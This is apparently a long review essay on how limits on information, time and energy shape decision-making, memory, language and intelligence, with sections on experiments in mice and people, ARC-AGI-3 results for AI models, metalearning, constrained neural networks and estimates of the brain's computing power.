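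With the best habit, it can be optimal to ignore information completely. Suppose a commuter's train usually leaves from platform A and sometimes from platform B. Going to the right platform is worth 1 and going to the wrong one 0. At β = 1, the departure board is not worth checking if the train leaves from A on more than 73% of days. The commuter should always walk to A, and will be wrong whenever the train leaves from B. At β = 3, the threshold rises to 95%. With more than two options, similar reasoning implies that people will consider a few of them and never look at the rest. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets* connects this result with evidence from marketing research that shoppers do this.

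People who limit how much information they process will also simplify their choices. If a shopkeeper's ideal price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 euros, choosing among 100 prices takes about 6.6 bits. Using only 25 and 75 takes one bit and misses the ideal by 12.50 euros on average, while using four prices takes two bits and misses by 6.25. Jung, Kim and colleagues showed in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* that agents with limited capacity tend to choose from a discrete set of actions even when a continuous range is available, so they repeat the same action while conditions change. Shops that keep a price for months and then change it by a round amount behave like this.

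Grouping things into categories can save bits in the same way. Telling apart 16 equally common animals takes four bits, but sorting them into eight to flee from and eight to ignore takes only one. *Resourceful Event-Predictive Inference* (Butz, 2022) describes a model by Genewein and colleagues that uses groups such as "food" and "dangerous animals" to make decisions with less information.

### Few bits, much computing

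A penalty on information is different from a penalty on computation. Someone copying a page of random digits transmits 3.3 bits per digit with little thought, while someone judging whether a chess position is lost may calculate for a long time to produce at most one bit. A theory that counts only how many bits the answer carries about the question would rank copying as harder.

The same thing can happen in a simple memory task. In one version, people see several coloured items, then see them again after a pause and say whether any of them changed. A change occurs half the time, so the answer carries at most one bit of information. But van den Berg and Ma (2018), in *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory*, found it hard to work out how best to divide memory among the items, because the value of remembering one item precisely depends on how precisely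 the person remembers the others. They could solve the problem for two items, but it quickly became intractable for more, so they had to assume that every remembered item gets an equal share.

Even with two items, the best policy was not obvious. When the reward for a correct answer was very small, it was best to remember neither item, and when it was large, it was best to remember both equally well. For rewards in between, it was best to remember one and ignore the other, although both were equally likely to change. A penalty on bits or precision determines which policy is best, but it doesn't account for the work of finding that policy, which in this case is much harder than the task itself.

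### Mice that look harder where it pays

Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Rational inattention in mice*, trained seven mice to compare two striped patterns and turn a wheel to choose the one whose stripes were closer to vertical. A correct choice earned some milkshake and a wrong one earned nothing. The patterns and the rule stayed the same across three environments, but the reward for a correct choice varied. In one environment, every correct choice earned the same amount. In another, patterns closer to vertical earned more, and in the third, patterns closer to horizontal earned more. Even in the third, the mice had to choose the more vertical of the two patterns, although its angle earned the smaller reward.

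If precision uses limited resources, mice should see angles most precisely where doing so brings them the most milkshake. The experimenters fitted models to the mice's choices and found that precision shifted towards the more highly rewarded angles in each environment. A model that calculated the best allocation of precision from the rewards fitted the choices better than a descriptive model with the same number of adjustable parameters. Letting the allocation take any shape did not improve the fit. In the model, a mouse that kept the best allocation for one environment when it moved to another would lose around 10% to 20% of its reward.

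The mice could have reached this allocation without solving any optimisation problem. Grujic and colleagues also tested a simple learning rule that adjusts precision after each trial according to the reward. The rule settled on nearly the same allocation and fitted the data equally well. This partly answers the question of who finds the best strategy, though the experimenters also fitted the speed of learning to the data.

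The details are tentative because there were so few mice and their precision was inferred from choices instead of measured in neurons. The model also penalises average sensory precision, which Grujic and colleagues relate to neural activity. It does not penalise the number of bits processed. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that animals economise on perception, but it does not test whether Shannon's measure is the right one for the resources that perception uses.

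### People with one, three or five seconds

Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun (2022) measured the cost in bits for people in *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*. They showed 16 people panels of symbols and asked them to sort each panel into one of two classes. Three particular groups of symbols could each be present or absent. The first was more common in class 1, the third was more common in class 2, and the second was equally common in both, so it was useless for telling the classes apart. Given these frequencies, someone who used only the first group would be right 72% of the time. Using the first and third together would raise that to 80%, the maximum.

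The experimenters varied the available resources by limiting the time for each answer, and then fitted β to the choices:

| Time allowed | Average time taken | Correct answers | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.8 seconds | 52% | 0.78 |
| 3 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 62% | 1.76 |
| 5 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 64% | 1.88 |

The fitted resource level, β, rose with the time people took, as expected if β measures a resource. People also earned close to the maximum possible for the number of bits their choices used. But the standard deviation of β between people was nearly as large as its average at every time limit, and the difference in accuracy between three and five seconds was not statistically reliable.

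When the simple model runs short of bits, it relies less on both the first and third groups of symbols. But people given one second kept using the first group and largely ignored the third, much like the simple rules that Gigerenzer studies. Lindig-León and colleagues could reproduce this only by giving the model a separate channel for each group of symbols, plus another for the decision. This larger model was also better than the simple one at predicting choices left out of the fitting (p = 0.028).

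So the total number of bits was not enough to predict behaviour, and the model also needed to represent how people divide up what they see. The performance that the larger model describes was still poor. People given one second did barely better than chance, although one group of symbols could have given them 72% accuracy.

### Remembering what is likely to matter

If memory has a fixed capacity, rate-distortion theory explains why people remember each item less precisely when they have more items to remember. In simulations from *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, the capacity is divided over more neurons as the number of items grows, so the error for each item increases.

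Van den Berg and Ma proposed that the total isn't fixed, and that people stop adding precision when it is no longer worth its cost. In most such experiments the experimenter asks about only one item, chosen at random. With eight items, each has only a one-in-eight chance of mattering, so it deserves less effort than a single item would. For a simple illustration, suppose the error on an item falls as 1/J, where J is the precision given to it, and each unit of precision costs λ. If the chance of being asked about the item is p, the person should minimise

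p/J + λJ

which gives J = √(p/λ). Going from one item to four cuts p to a quarter and so halves the precision of each item. If people instead divided a fixed total equally, precision would fall to a quarter.

Van den Berg and Ma fitted a more realistic version to nine published experiments with a total of 114 participants. In the six experiments where all items were equally likely to matter, the model fitted better than one that divides a fixed total precision equally among the items. It fitted about as well as the best existing formula, which describes how precision declines as items are added but doesn't explain why. The total precision people used also varied with the number of items. It was higher for three items than for one or six, and peaked at about 3.5.

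In the other three experiments, some items were more likely to matter than others, so the experimenters could separate the effect of the number of items from the effect of each item's importance. The model predicted that the total would peak at a probability of about 0.36, and the observed peak was 0.38. People remembered items more precisely when those items were more likely to matter. Eight of the 47 participants in these experiments seem to have ignored the least likely items, which the model allows when the chance of being asked about an item is too low.

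However, a rival model in which people divide a fixed amount of memory in the best way explained these three experiments equally well. It fitted 20 of the 47 people better, while the model in which people also choose the total fitted the other 27 better. The evidence that people put memory where it is most useful is therefore strong, but the evidence that they also choose how much to use is weaker and comes mainly from the shape of the total. The idea that they choose how much to use does agree with the copying experiments, in which people remembered more when looking back took more effort.

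### Languages that ask little of memory

Limits on information may also have shaped something that no individual designed. People produce and hear speech one sound at a time, and they predict what comes next from what they have just heard. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, measured how much a listener has to keep in mind to do this as well as possible. Their measure, predictive information, is the mutual information between the past and the future of a stream of symbols:

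E = I(past; future)

It is low when a few recent symbols predict the next one almost as well as the whole past does.

Suppose a message consists of two words, each independently "aaaa" or "bbbb" with equal probability. If the speaker says one word after the other, the listener has to remember one bit in the middle of a word and nothing between the words. If the speaker alternates letters from the two words, the listener has to remember both words for most of the message. Both orders use the same letters, but averaged over the seven points between letters, the listener holds 0.86 bits when the words are spoken in turn and 1.71 bits when they are alternated.

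Futrell and Hahn first tested artificial languages. In one simulation, the meanings were the results of three weighted coins, and each had a three-letter code made from two letters. Of the 40,320 such codes, those with the lowest predictive information were exactly the ones in which each letter gave the result of one coin, as separate words express separate facts. When two of the coins were strongly correlated, it became better to express those two as a unit. This may be why "cat" has no separate parts meaning "furry" and "four-legged", since the properties of cats go together. Number is nearly independent of those properties, so English gives it a separate ending in "cats".

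They then compared real languages with altered versions:

- In all 61 languages tested, the real vocabulary had lower predictive information than versions with the sounds of each word rearranged.
- Real noun endings in five languages did better than most of 10,000 random rearrangements of each kind. The effect was weakest in Latin, whose endings combine several meanings.
- Real pairs of adjectives and nouns did better than the large majority of rearranged pairs in all 12 languages tested.
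- Of the possible orders for words like "the", "three", "cute" and "cats", those with lower predictive information are more common around the world (a correlation of −0.69).

Saarland University (2025) gives the example of "green five the cars", a jumbled phrase that disrupts the sequence of cues a listener expects.

The range of languages and levels makes this the broadest of the four tests, but it is the least direct because Futrell and Hahn measured languages rather than listeners. They leave open how languages came to have this structure. Speakers might prefer phrases that are easy to produce, or children might learn languages with short-range patterns more easily. Predictive information is the same for a sequence and its reverse, so it cannot explain why people tend to mention familiar things first. Languages also contain long-distance connections, as when a pronoun refers to someone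 mentioned several sentences earlier.

### What does a bit cost?

The main objection to all these theories is that they measure information processing in bits, which are not a measure of energy or neurons. If nothing physical determines the penalty for each bit, these theories are as open as resource rationality to the complaint that theorists choose penalties to fit the behaviour.

In Ortega and Braun's theory, the work required is proportional to the information, but the work per bit depends on the device, and the theory does not supply that figure for a brain. Their starting example is a gas molecule that could be anywhere in a box. Pushing it into one half with a piston fixes one bit and takes at least kT ln 2 of work, the same as the Landauer limit, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A train can also store a bit by facing north or south, but turning it round takes far more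 work.

A brain may not use the same amount of resources for every bit. The decision models count only the bits that link a situation to an action, so, like behavioural throughput, they leave out most of the work of watching for rare events. They also leave out the distance a signal travels, which may matter because Levy and Calvert estimate that communication uses far more of the cortex's energy than computation does. Van den Berg and Ma avoided bits for a related reason, which is that the number of spikes in a single trial is clearly tied to the resources a brain uses, whereas the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities is not.

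The model's penalty for precision, λ, was also unstable, with its average fitted value varying about 200-fold across the nine experiments. Part of this spread comes from the model's other adjustable parameter, which sets how much a large error matters compared with a small one. That parameter also differed greatly between experiments, and values of λ fitted with different scales of error are not directly comparable. No one has found a standard penalty for precision that carries over from one experiment to the next.

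The same problem affects β. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves every choice unchanged, so the value of β means nothing until someone has measured utility. The effect of β is also easy to confuse with that of the habit. An agent who chooses the better action 73% of the time might have an even habit and β = 1, or a habit of choosing the better action 12% of the time and β = 3. Ortega and Braun also allow β to be negative, to describe a pessimist who expects the worst, which is hard to reconcile with treating β as an amount of a resource.

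Experimenters can separate habit from resources by changing the rewards. For two actions, the formula can be written as

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[p0/(1 − p0)] + β × (difference in utility)

The habit sets the starting point and β sets the slope, so the theory can be tested. If a reward of 1 makes people whose habit favours neither option choose correctly 73% of the time, a reward of 2 should raise this to 88% and a reward of 3 to 95%. In laboratory experiments, Caplin and Dean found that people's mistakes responded less to incentives than the model with Shannon's cost function implies, and they proposed a more general function that fits better. Shannon's measure may therefore be a convenient approximation of the costs people face rather than an exact description.

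A good fit to the formula would not settle the question either, because other theories lead to the same formula. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025) show in *Decision, Inference, and Information* that active inference gives the same combination of a habit and a precision parameter. In that theory, agents act to make their observations match their preferences and to reduce uncertainty. Butz reports that cognitive scientists' biggest criticism of both active inference and information costs is that they are hard to test, particularly because they don't specify what model of the world the brain uses.

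*Mental Effort and Information-Processing Costs* (Trujillo, 2019) looked for signs of the resource level in the brain. Trujillo recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people sorted striped patterns into categories, in an easier and a harder task. He estimated each person's resource level from their choices, and a quantity called free energy from the recordings. The two were negatively correlated, as the theory predicts, which is evidence that the estimated resource level is related to brain activity. People who used more resources also rated the work as harder, but only in the harder task. However, Trujillo calculated free energy from how well a computer could classify the recordings. It is therefore a measure of information, and the study does not show how many joules the brain uses per bit.

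The price can reflect something other than energy. For Sims's shopkeeper, the price of a bit of attention is the value of what she could have done with it elsewhere, which can change from day to day. But, as with resource rationality, researchers have to establish the price independently of the choices. The classification study partly does this, because β rose when the experimenters allowed more time. Padamsey's experiments, in which food restriction reduced the precision of mice's visual cortex, suggest a way to test whether energy sets the price of precision. If it does, restricting food before the milkshake task should raise the fitted price by an amount that matches the energy the cortex saves.

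## Whether human intelligence owes its form to its limits

Limits on time or information can explain why a shopkeeper adjusts her prices late, or why a chess player stops thinking after six seconds. Griffiths makes the much broader claim that human intelligence owes its general form to limits on time, computation and communication, which lead people to learn from few examples, break problems into parts and teach one another through language. A machine without those limits could be highly intelligent and have none of these abilities.

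People have to solve every problem under these limits. The argument is that each limit makes some ways of solving problems better than others, and that evolution, learning and culture have fitted human minds to the better ways. On this view, human abilities reflect the limits, and an agent without the limits does not need the abilities. Hardly anyone disputes that the limits exist, but it is less clear that they are enough to produce the abilities, or that the abilities depend on them.

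### What each limit favours

Limited time means limited data, so people need a good inductive bias. The length of a life also affects when exploring is worthwhile. Suppose a familiar restaurant is worth 7, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. Someone with only one meal left should go to the familiar place, because the new one is worth 6 on average. Someone with ten meals left should try the new one. If it is better, they can eat there for the other nine meals, and if it is worse, they can go back to the familiar place. They can expect a total of 82.5 this way, compared with 70 if they never try it. Griffiths cites a proposal that childhood is a long period of exploration for this reason.

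Limited computation favours subgoals. Suppose a journey has 20 junctions, each with a left and a right turn, which gives about a million possible routes. A traveller who knows three landmarks, five junctions apart, can plan each of the four stretches separately, which means comparing 32 routes four times, or 128 in all. The best route may not pass the landmarks, but the traveller will find a decent one. An agent with enough computation could plan the whole journey at once. Go experts have said that some moves by new AI systems look alien, and Griffiths thinks this is because the moves serve no recognisable subgoal. The program chose them because they made winning slightly more likely many moves later.

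In his Rubik's cube example, a solver needs at most 20 moves with a vast table and about 50 with a booklet, which shows how much memory subgoals can save. A complete table of the best next move for each of the cube's 4.3 × 10^19 positions would need about 4 bits per position, or 22 billion gigabytes. That is over 400,000 times the 50 terabytes that a brain's synapses could hold at most. A human solver who has memorised 300 sequences of a dozen moves each has stored about 2 kilobytes, so saving 30 moves takes about 10^16 times as much memory. Actual programs combine much smaller tables with a search, so even fast computers economise on memory when a problem is big enough.

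Limited communication favours language, teaching and institutions that accumulate knowledge. Griffiths compares a society to a particle filter, an algorithm that approximates ideal reasoning by spreading hypotheses over many simple processors. Suppose half the adults in a village believe a plant cures fever and half believe it does nothing. A patient who eats it has an 80% chance of recovering if the cure works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. If a patient eats it and recovers, and young people choose their teachers in proportion to how well each teacher's belief predicted the recovery, 67% of the next generation will believe in the cure. After one more recovery in each of the next two generations, 89% will. An ideal reasoner who saw all three recoveries would also be 89% sure, although no villager saw more than one or considered more than one belief. This match depends on pupils choosing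 teachers well and copying them accurately.

### Animals with the same limits

Griffiths notes that all vertebrates share these limits, yet no other vertebrate solves Rubik's cubes or publishes journals. The limits are therefore not sufficient to produce human intelligence. This does not contradict Griffiths, who set out to explain how people differ from machines. A gazelle also has little time to learn, and it copes by running shortly after birth. Scarcity favours some solution to a problem, and built-in behaviour can work as well as fast learning.

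Something else must therefore explain why people solved the problem their way. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, say that the distinctive features of human thought remain poorly understood. Many theories attribute them to a single adaptation, such as grammar or the ability to reason about other minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue instead that a limit on capacity loosened, leaving people with more of it than other animals. They define capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a brain can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning.

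They point out that other primates have partial versions of nearly every ability that theorists have called uniquely human, including imitation, teaching and following another's gaze. In one study they cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned to open a puzzle box in one or two stages by watching others, but only children aged three and four could copy a three-stage solution. A gradual increase in capacity can also produce abrupt changes in behaviour. Recognising that a sequence has the pattern ABAB requires holding four items in mind, so an animal that can hold only three will never notice it.

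Their theory explains why crows and their relatives, whose neurons are packed about as densely as those of primates, do about as well as non-human primates on many tasks. However, researchers have hardly studied the information rates of whole animals, apart from the estimate for tethered flies, so the claim that people process more bits per second than apes still needs a direct test.

The two theories are compatible. A chimpanzee presumably lacks the capacity to learn the methods in a Rubik's cube booklet, and a machine with 22 billion gigabytes of memory would not need them. People may fall in between, with enough capacity to use a compact method but not enough to do without one. If so, a full explanation of human problem-solving has to include both people's limits and their greater capacity compared with other primates.

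Archaeology suggests that mental capacity and culture developed at different times. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) compares sequences of signs made by ice-age hunter-gatherers in Central Europe with early writing. The ice-age sequences had about as much entropy as the earliest form of proto-cuneiform, the Mesopotamian precursor of writing, and less than its later forms. Entropy gives only an upper limit on how much the signs could have meant. If people could already handle such a system more than 40,000 years ago, writing took over 30,000 more years to appear, and the accumulation of culture would explain that delay better than a change in brains.

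### Machines that learn unfamiliar games

Learning quickly in a new situation used to be a standard example of something people did well and machines did badly. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) designed *ARC-AGI-3* to measure this with simple games that come without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has at most seven controls (five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell), and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures so that players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also checked that a million random moves would not complete any level after the first.

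The score depends on how many moves a player makes compared with people who are also new to the game, and not on how much the player thinks between moves. The test therefore limits experience but not computation, which isolates the first of Griffiths's three limits.

People could solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but in March 2026 the most capable AI models scored under 1%. By the middle of the year OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%, before Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reached 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard setup and 100% on an adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes this gap.

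GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics for this model after the launch, so the details are less certain than the overall result. The models also worked in ways that Griffiths associates with limited minds. GPT-6 Astra summarised each game as a short set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

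These results show that an agent trained on far more data than any person could read can learn quickly from a few observations. They do not show that it would have this ability if nothing were ever scarce, because the test itself limits the agent's experience. Griffiths expected machines to resemble people where they face the same constraints, such as when learning about a new user from a few interactions. These abilities seem to depend more on the constraints of the task than on those of the agent.

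The difference between the two setups is evidence that tighter memory handicapped these models. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, and with it GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for GPT-5.6 Sol, which then completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

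Thinking harder about each move, however, lowered GPT-6 Astra's total cost, because it made fewer moves. On the standard setup, it scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. Resource rationality describes this trade-off, which arises here in a machine whose designers can buy as much computation as they want.

The scores from March probably understated how well machines could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the games, which use short strings instead of grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of moves. The text versions could not reproduce puzzles whose logic is essentially spatial, so they may have been easier. Still, part of the early gap seems to have come from machines' difficulty in reading pictures rather than in learning rules.

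### Evolution as pretraining

People also begin with an advantage inherited from their ancestors. Griffiths suggests that evolution does for people roughly what pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of data, does for a machine. On this view, a person who seems to learn from a few examples is building on their ancestors' enormous amount of experience.

Computer scientists imitate this process with metalearning, in which a system practises on many tasks until it becomes good at learning new ones. One well-known method looks for the starting point θ that minimises

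L(θ) = Σ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

Here Lₜ measures the error on task t, and φₜ is where the learner ends up after one step from θ to reduce that error. The learner is judged only after this step, so the best θ is the one that leads to the lowest error after it.

For example, suppose each task is to guess a hidden number, which is 8 in half the tasks and 12 in the rest, and each step halves the learner's error. The best starting point is 10, which the table compares with starting from 0.

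| Steps allowed per task | Average error, starting from 0 | Average error, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The good starting point makes a large difference after one step but hardly matters after ten. Griffiths argues that the same is true of evolution, where tuning an animal's starting point helps only because the animal will have limited time to learn.

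This reply explains why both people and pretrained machines can learn quickly, but it also weakens the original argument. People need to learn from little data because their lives are short, but if evolution supplied the data, their ability to do so came from abundant experience. A machine with abundant experience can acquire the ability too. The argument still supports the claim that any agent needs a good inductive bias when it has little data to learn from.

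The comparison is also imperfect because language models learn from human writing, which evolution did not have. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that language may be a key to both human intelligence and more general AI, and points to how much a large network acquires by learning only to predict text. A language model that writes out rules and sets itself subgoals may have picked up those habits from people, whose limits could have shaped them. If so, the ARC-AGI-3 results do not count strongly against Griffiths, because human limits partly shaped the models' behaviour too.

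A better test would use a system that never learned from people. Griffiths's example of AlphaGo Zero comes close, because it learned Go only by playing against itself. Experts found its play hard to interpret in terms of human goals, which agrees with his prediction, although this is one system in one game.

### Putting limits on artificial networks

Experimenters can also impose a limit on a network and watch what develops, an idea that goes back at least to a 1993 paper by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, *Learning and development in neural networks*. Elman trained small networks to predict the next word of sentences such as "the boys who chase the dog run", where the verb has to agree with "boys" and not with the nearer "dog". The networks failed when they saw the whole language from the start, but succeeded if he began with simple sentences, or if he wiped their memory every few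 words early on and gradually lengthened the interval. This fitted the psychologist Elissa Newport's proposal that children learn languages well partly because they take in small pieces.

Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not confirm Elman's result in 1999. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, they found that networks could learn artificial languages from the full set of sentences, and that delaying the complex ones made learning worse as the language became more like English. In 2023 the BabyLM competition asked entrants to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. Many entrants ordered the text from simple to complex, and the organisers found this seldom helped. Elman's result is therefore weak evidence that early limits help a learner, though Newport's idea about children could still be right for other reasons.

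Limits on energy have more reliable effects. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) gave networks of 784 units handwritten digits in numerical order, with nine followed by zero. Each unit received the brightness of one pixel. Training minimised an estimate of the energy the units would use on spikes and synaptic transmission, and it could change only the connections between units, not the strength of the input.

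The networks learned to predict the next digit and send each unit an inhibitory signal that cancelled the expected input. Some units carried predictions, and others responded when the experimenters inserted a digit out of order. When the experimenters disabled the prediction units, the networks still cancelled a blurred average of all the digits but could no longer improve their predictions as the series went on. Many neuroscientists think the brain cancels predictable input in a similar way, a theory called predictive coding. Earlier modellers usually built the necessary wiring in by hand.

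Part of this result follows from the way the experimenters measured energy. If a unit receives x from the image and r from the rest of the network, they penalised the size of x + r. The penalty is smallest when r = −x, so a network can minimise it only by producing a negative copy of the next image, which is a prediction. The separate kinds of unit are more informative because the penalty did not require them. The result also depends on predictable input. If the digits had come in random order, the network could have cancelled only their average.

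In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (2023), Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues trained networks on a simple navigation task, placing the units in a three-dimensional space and penalising long connections. The networks developed modules, groups of units with many connections inside the group and few outside it, as brains do. Units with related roles also ended up near one another. Networks trained on the same task with a penalty on connections but none on distance showed these features less. The modules are unsurprising, since short connections favour local groups, but the results show that a distance penalty and an ordinary task can produce several brain-like features together.

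Those limits changed how a network worked inside without making it more capable. A limit on inherited information seems to do more. The genome holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, which is at most 1/60,000 of what it would take to specify the strength of every synapse, so it can pass on only rules for building circuits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, imitated this by training a large network and then a much smaller one that had to regenerate the large network's connections. Even when they compressed the connections by several orders of magnitude, the regenerated network could perform nearly as well as the original before any further training. On complex problems, but not simple ones, it also adapted better to new tasks, apparently because compression kept the general structure and lost the details.

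The simulations in *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* show that a limit does not produce benefits by itself. A network whose synapses failed randomly at a fixed rate used more energy than one with reliable synapses. It saved energy only when it could learn which synapses to keep reliable, and it then concentrated its energy on a small, important subset. The network also forgot less of its earlier tasks as it learned new ones, but only after the researchers made those important synapses harder to change.

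Across these experiments, limits produced prediction, modules and compact inherited structure, but none of the networks developed subgoals, teaching or language. Those may need larger systems, or several agents that have to cooperate. Experimental evidence for Griffiths's other two limits is therefore still missing.

### Must every finite agent be shaped by scarcity?

Recent papers go further than Griffiths, who allows that machines may have a different kind of intelligence. *Less is More* calls limits catalysts of creativity and abstraction, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes human intelligence as "a low-bandwidth phenomenon" that consists in finding compact solutions. Part of the case in *Less is More* is already out of date. In August 2025 it cited AI systems' difficulty in composing solutions to unfamiliar problems, but a year later models were composing such solutions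 in ARC-AGI-3, where the later levels depend on this ability.

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that language and logic are physical necessities for a scalable intelligence and not products of culture. Any agent has finite memory, computation and energy, and the world contains far more detail than the agent can store, so it must group many detailed situations into a few meaningful ones. Li argues that these groups must be discrete, that they must combine like parts, and that rules about them must apply across contexts, which makes the resulting system resemble a language.

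Li's best argument is about repetition. To learn that one thing leads to another, an agent has to meet the same situation more than once. If there are X equally likely observations and the agent makes T of them, the chance that any two are identical is about

1 − exp(−T²/2X)

Suppose a person makes ten observations a second for 80 years, about 25 billion in all. If each observation consists of 60 independent yes-or-no details, an exact repeat is almost certain. With 80 details, the chance of a repeat is about one in 4,000, and a glance at a room contains far more than 80. An agent that treated every observation as unique would never learn anything, so an agent that learns has to ignore most differences.

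This shows that a learner needs some notion of similarity, but a smooth one is enough. An agent could treat today's weather as 90% similar to yesterday's without sorting either into a category. The argument also concerns a shortage of data, Griffiths's first limit, which more energy or memory would not remove.

Li's argument from energy is weaker, because the limit it gives is too far above anything a brain does to explain why people think in words. Li divides the most power an agent can use by the Landauer limit to get a cap on how complex a change of mental state can be. For a brain using 20 watts at body temperature, the cap is about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, enough to erase the whole table for the Rubik's cube 37 times a second. Even if real neurons are 10^8 times less efficient, as Levy and Calvert calculated for neural computation, the cap would still be over 600,000 times the most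 that one optic nerve can deliver.

The derivation also mixes two quantities. The Landauer limit applies to the bits a system erases, but Li applies it to the length of the shortest description of a change. The instruction "set every bit to zero" is very short, yet carrying it out on a full one-terabyte disk erases up to 8 trillion bits. Li also claims in the summary to prove the limit, but introduces it as a postulate in the main text.

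Limited information sometimes leads to discrete categories, as Jung, Kim and colleagues found for agents choosing prices or other actions, but not always. When a quantity follows a bell curve and the penalty for an error is proportional to its square, the best policy at a limited number of bits uses a continuous range of responses. Noise is a better reason for discreteness. Computer chips use two voltages so that they can restore a slightly wrong voltage to the nearest correct one, and a mind that reasons in many steps might need categories for a similar reason.

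Li points out that natural languages, programming languages and mathematical notation all have the same structure, but people invented all three, so they are not independent cases. More generally, Bakshi (2026) notes in *What General Intelligence Requires* that human intelligence is the only example of general intelligence available for study, so it is hard to separate what any intelligence needs from what people happen to have. AI systems trained on human writing do not solve this problem. Li also cites Futrell and Hahn, whose work explains why languages have certain structures when listeners must predict one sound at a time, but does not show that every limited agent needs a language.

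*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) agrees that scarcity encouraged symbolic reasoning but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. People used symbols, database tables and simplified models because they could not compute with anything richer. As computational models capture more of the world's detail, the need for explicit symbols declines. Knowing that an agent is finite therefore tells us little about how it compresses the world, because a table of 22 billion gigabytes is finite too. That depends on how much the agent can store and compute, and on what the task demands.

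Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, believes that parts of human thought arise from biological restrictions, and turns this idea into hypotheses with conditions that would refute them. One is that agents will become better at prediction if acting, remembering and frequent relearning use up limited resources. The evidence would count against this if tighter limits merely made the agents fail. Another is that agents will plan better if they can write themselves private, language-like notes through a narrow channel. This would be refuted if the notes became redundant, or if agents without them did equally well with the same amount of computation. Csaky has proposed these experiments but has not reported results. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, models given less memory did worse, which gives some early reason to doubt the first hypothesis, but their memory was restricted only after training.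 A fair test would impose the limits throughout training and vary how tight they are.

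## The resource limits of artificial agents

Griffiths expects machines to resemble people where they face the same constraints, so his argument depends partly on which resources are limited for machines. For most resources, a machine's limits differ from a brain's by several orders of magnitude, sometimes in the brain's favour.

### Computing speed and power

Engineers rate computers in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. Brains don't add and multiply numbers as chips do, so nobody can count their FLOP/s directly. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge when planning a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design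 might need far fewer.

His main method counts the signals between neurons. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and neurons that fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. If a model needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. These firing rates are lower than most such estimates assume, but they agree with what Lennie's energy budget allows.

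Another method estimates the brain's computation by scaling up from an artificial network. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy uses about 10^9 operations per image, or 10^10 a second if it processes ten images a second, as people can. Suppose this is 1% of the work of the visual cortex, that matching people fully would take 100 times as many operations, and that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The whole brain would then need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his values for the first two assumptions "very made-up".

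Carlsmith also calculated that an ideal computer running on 20 watts, the power the brain uses, could perform about 10^21 operations a second on 8-bit numbers without breaking the Landauer limit. A fourth method, which he didn't vet, uses the rate at which the brain moves information. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He interviewed more than 30 experts and found no consensus.

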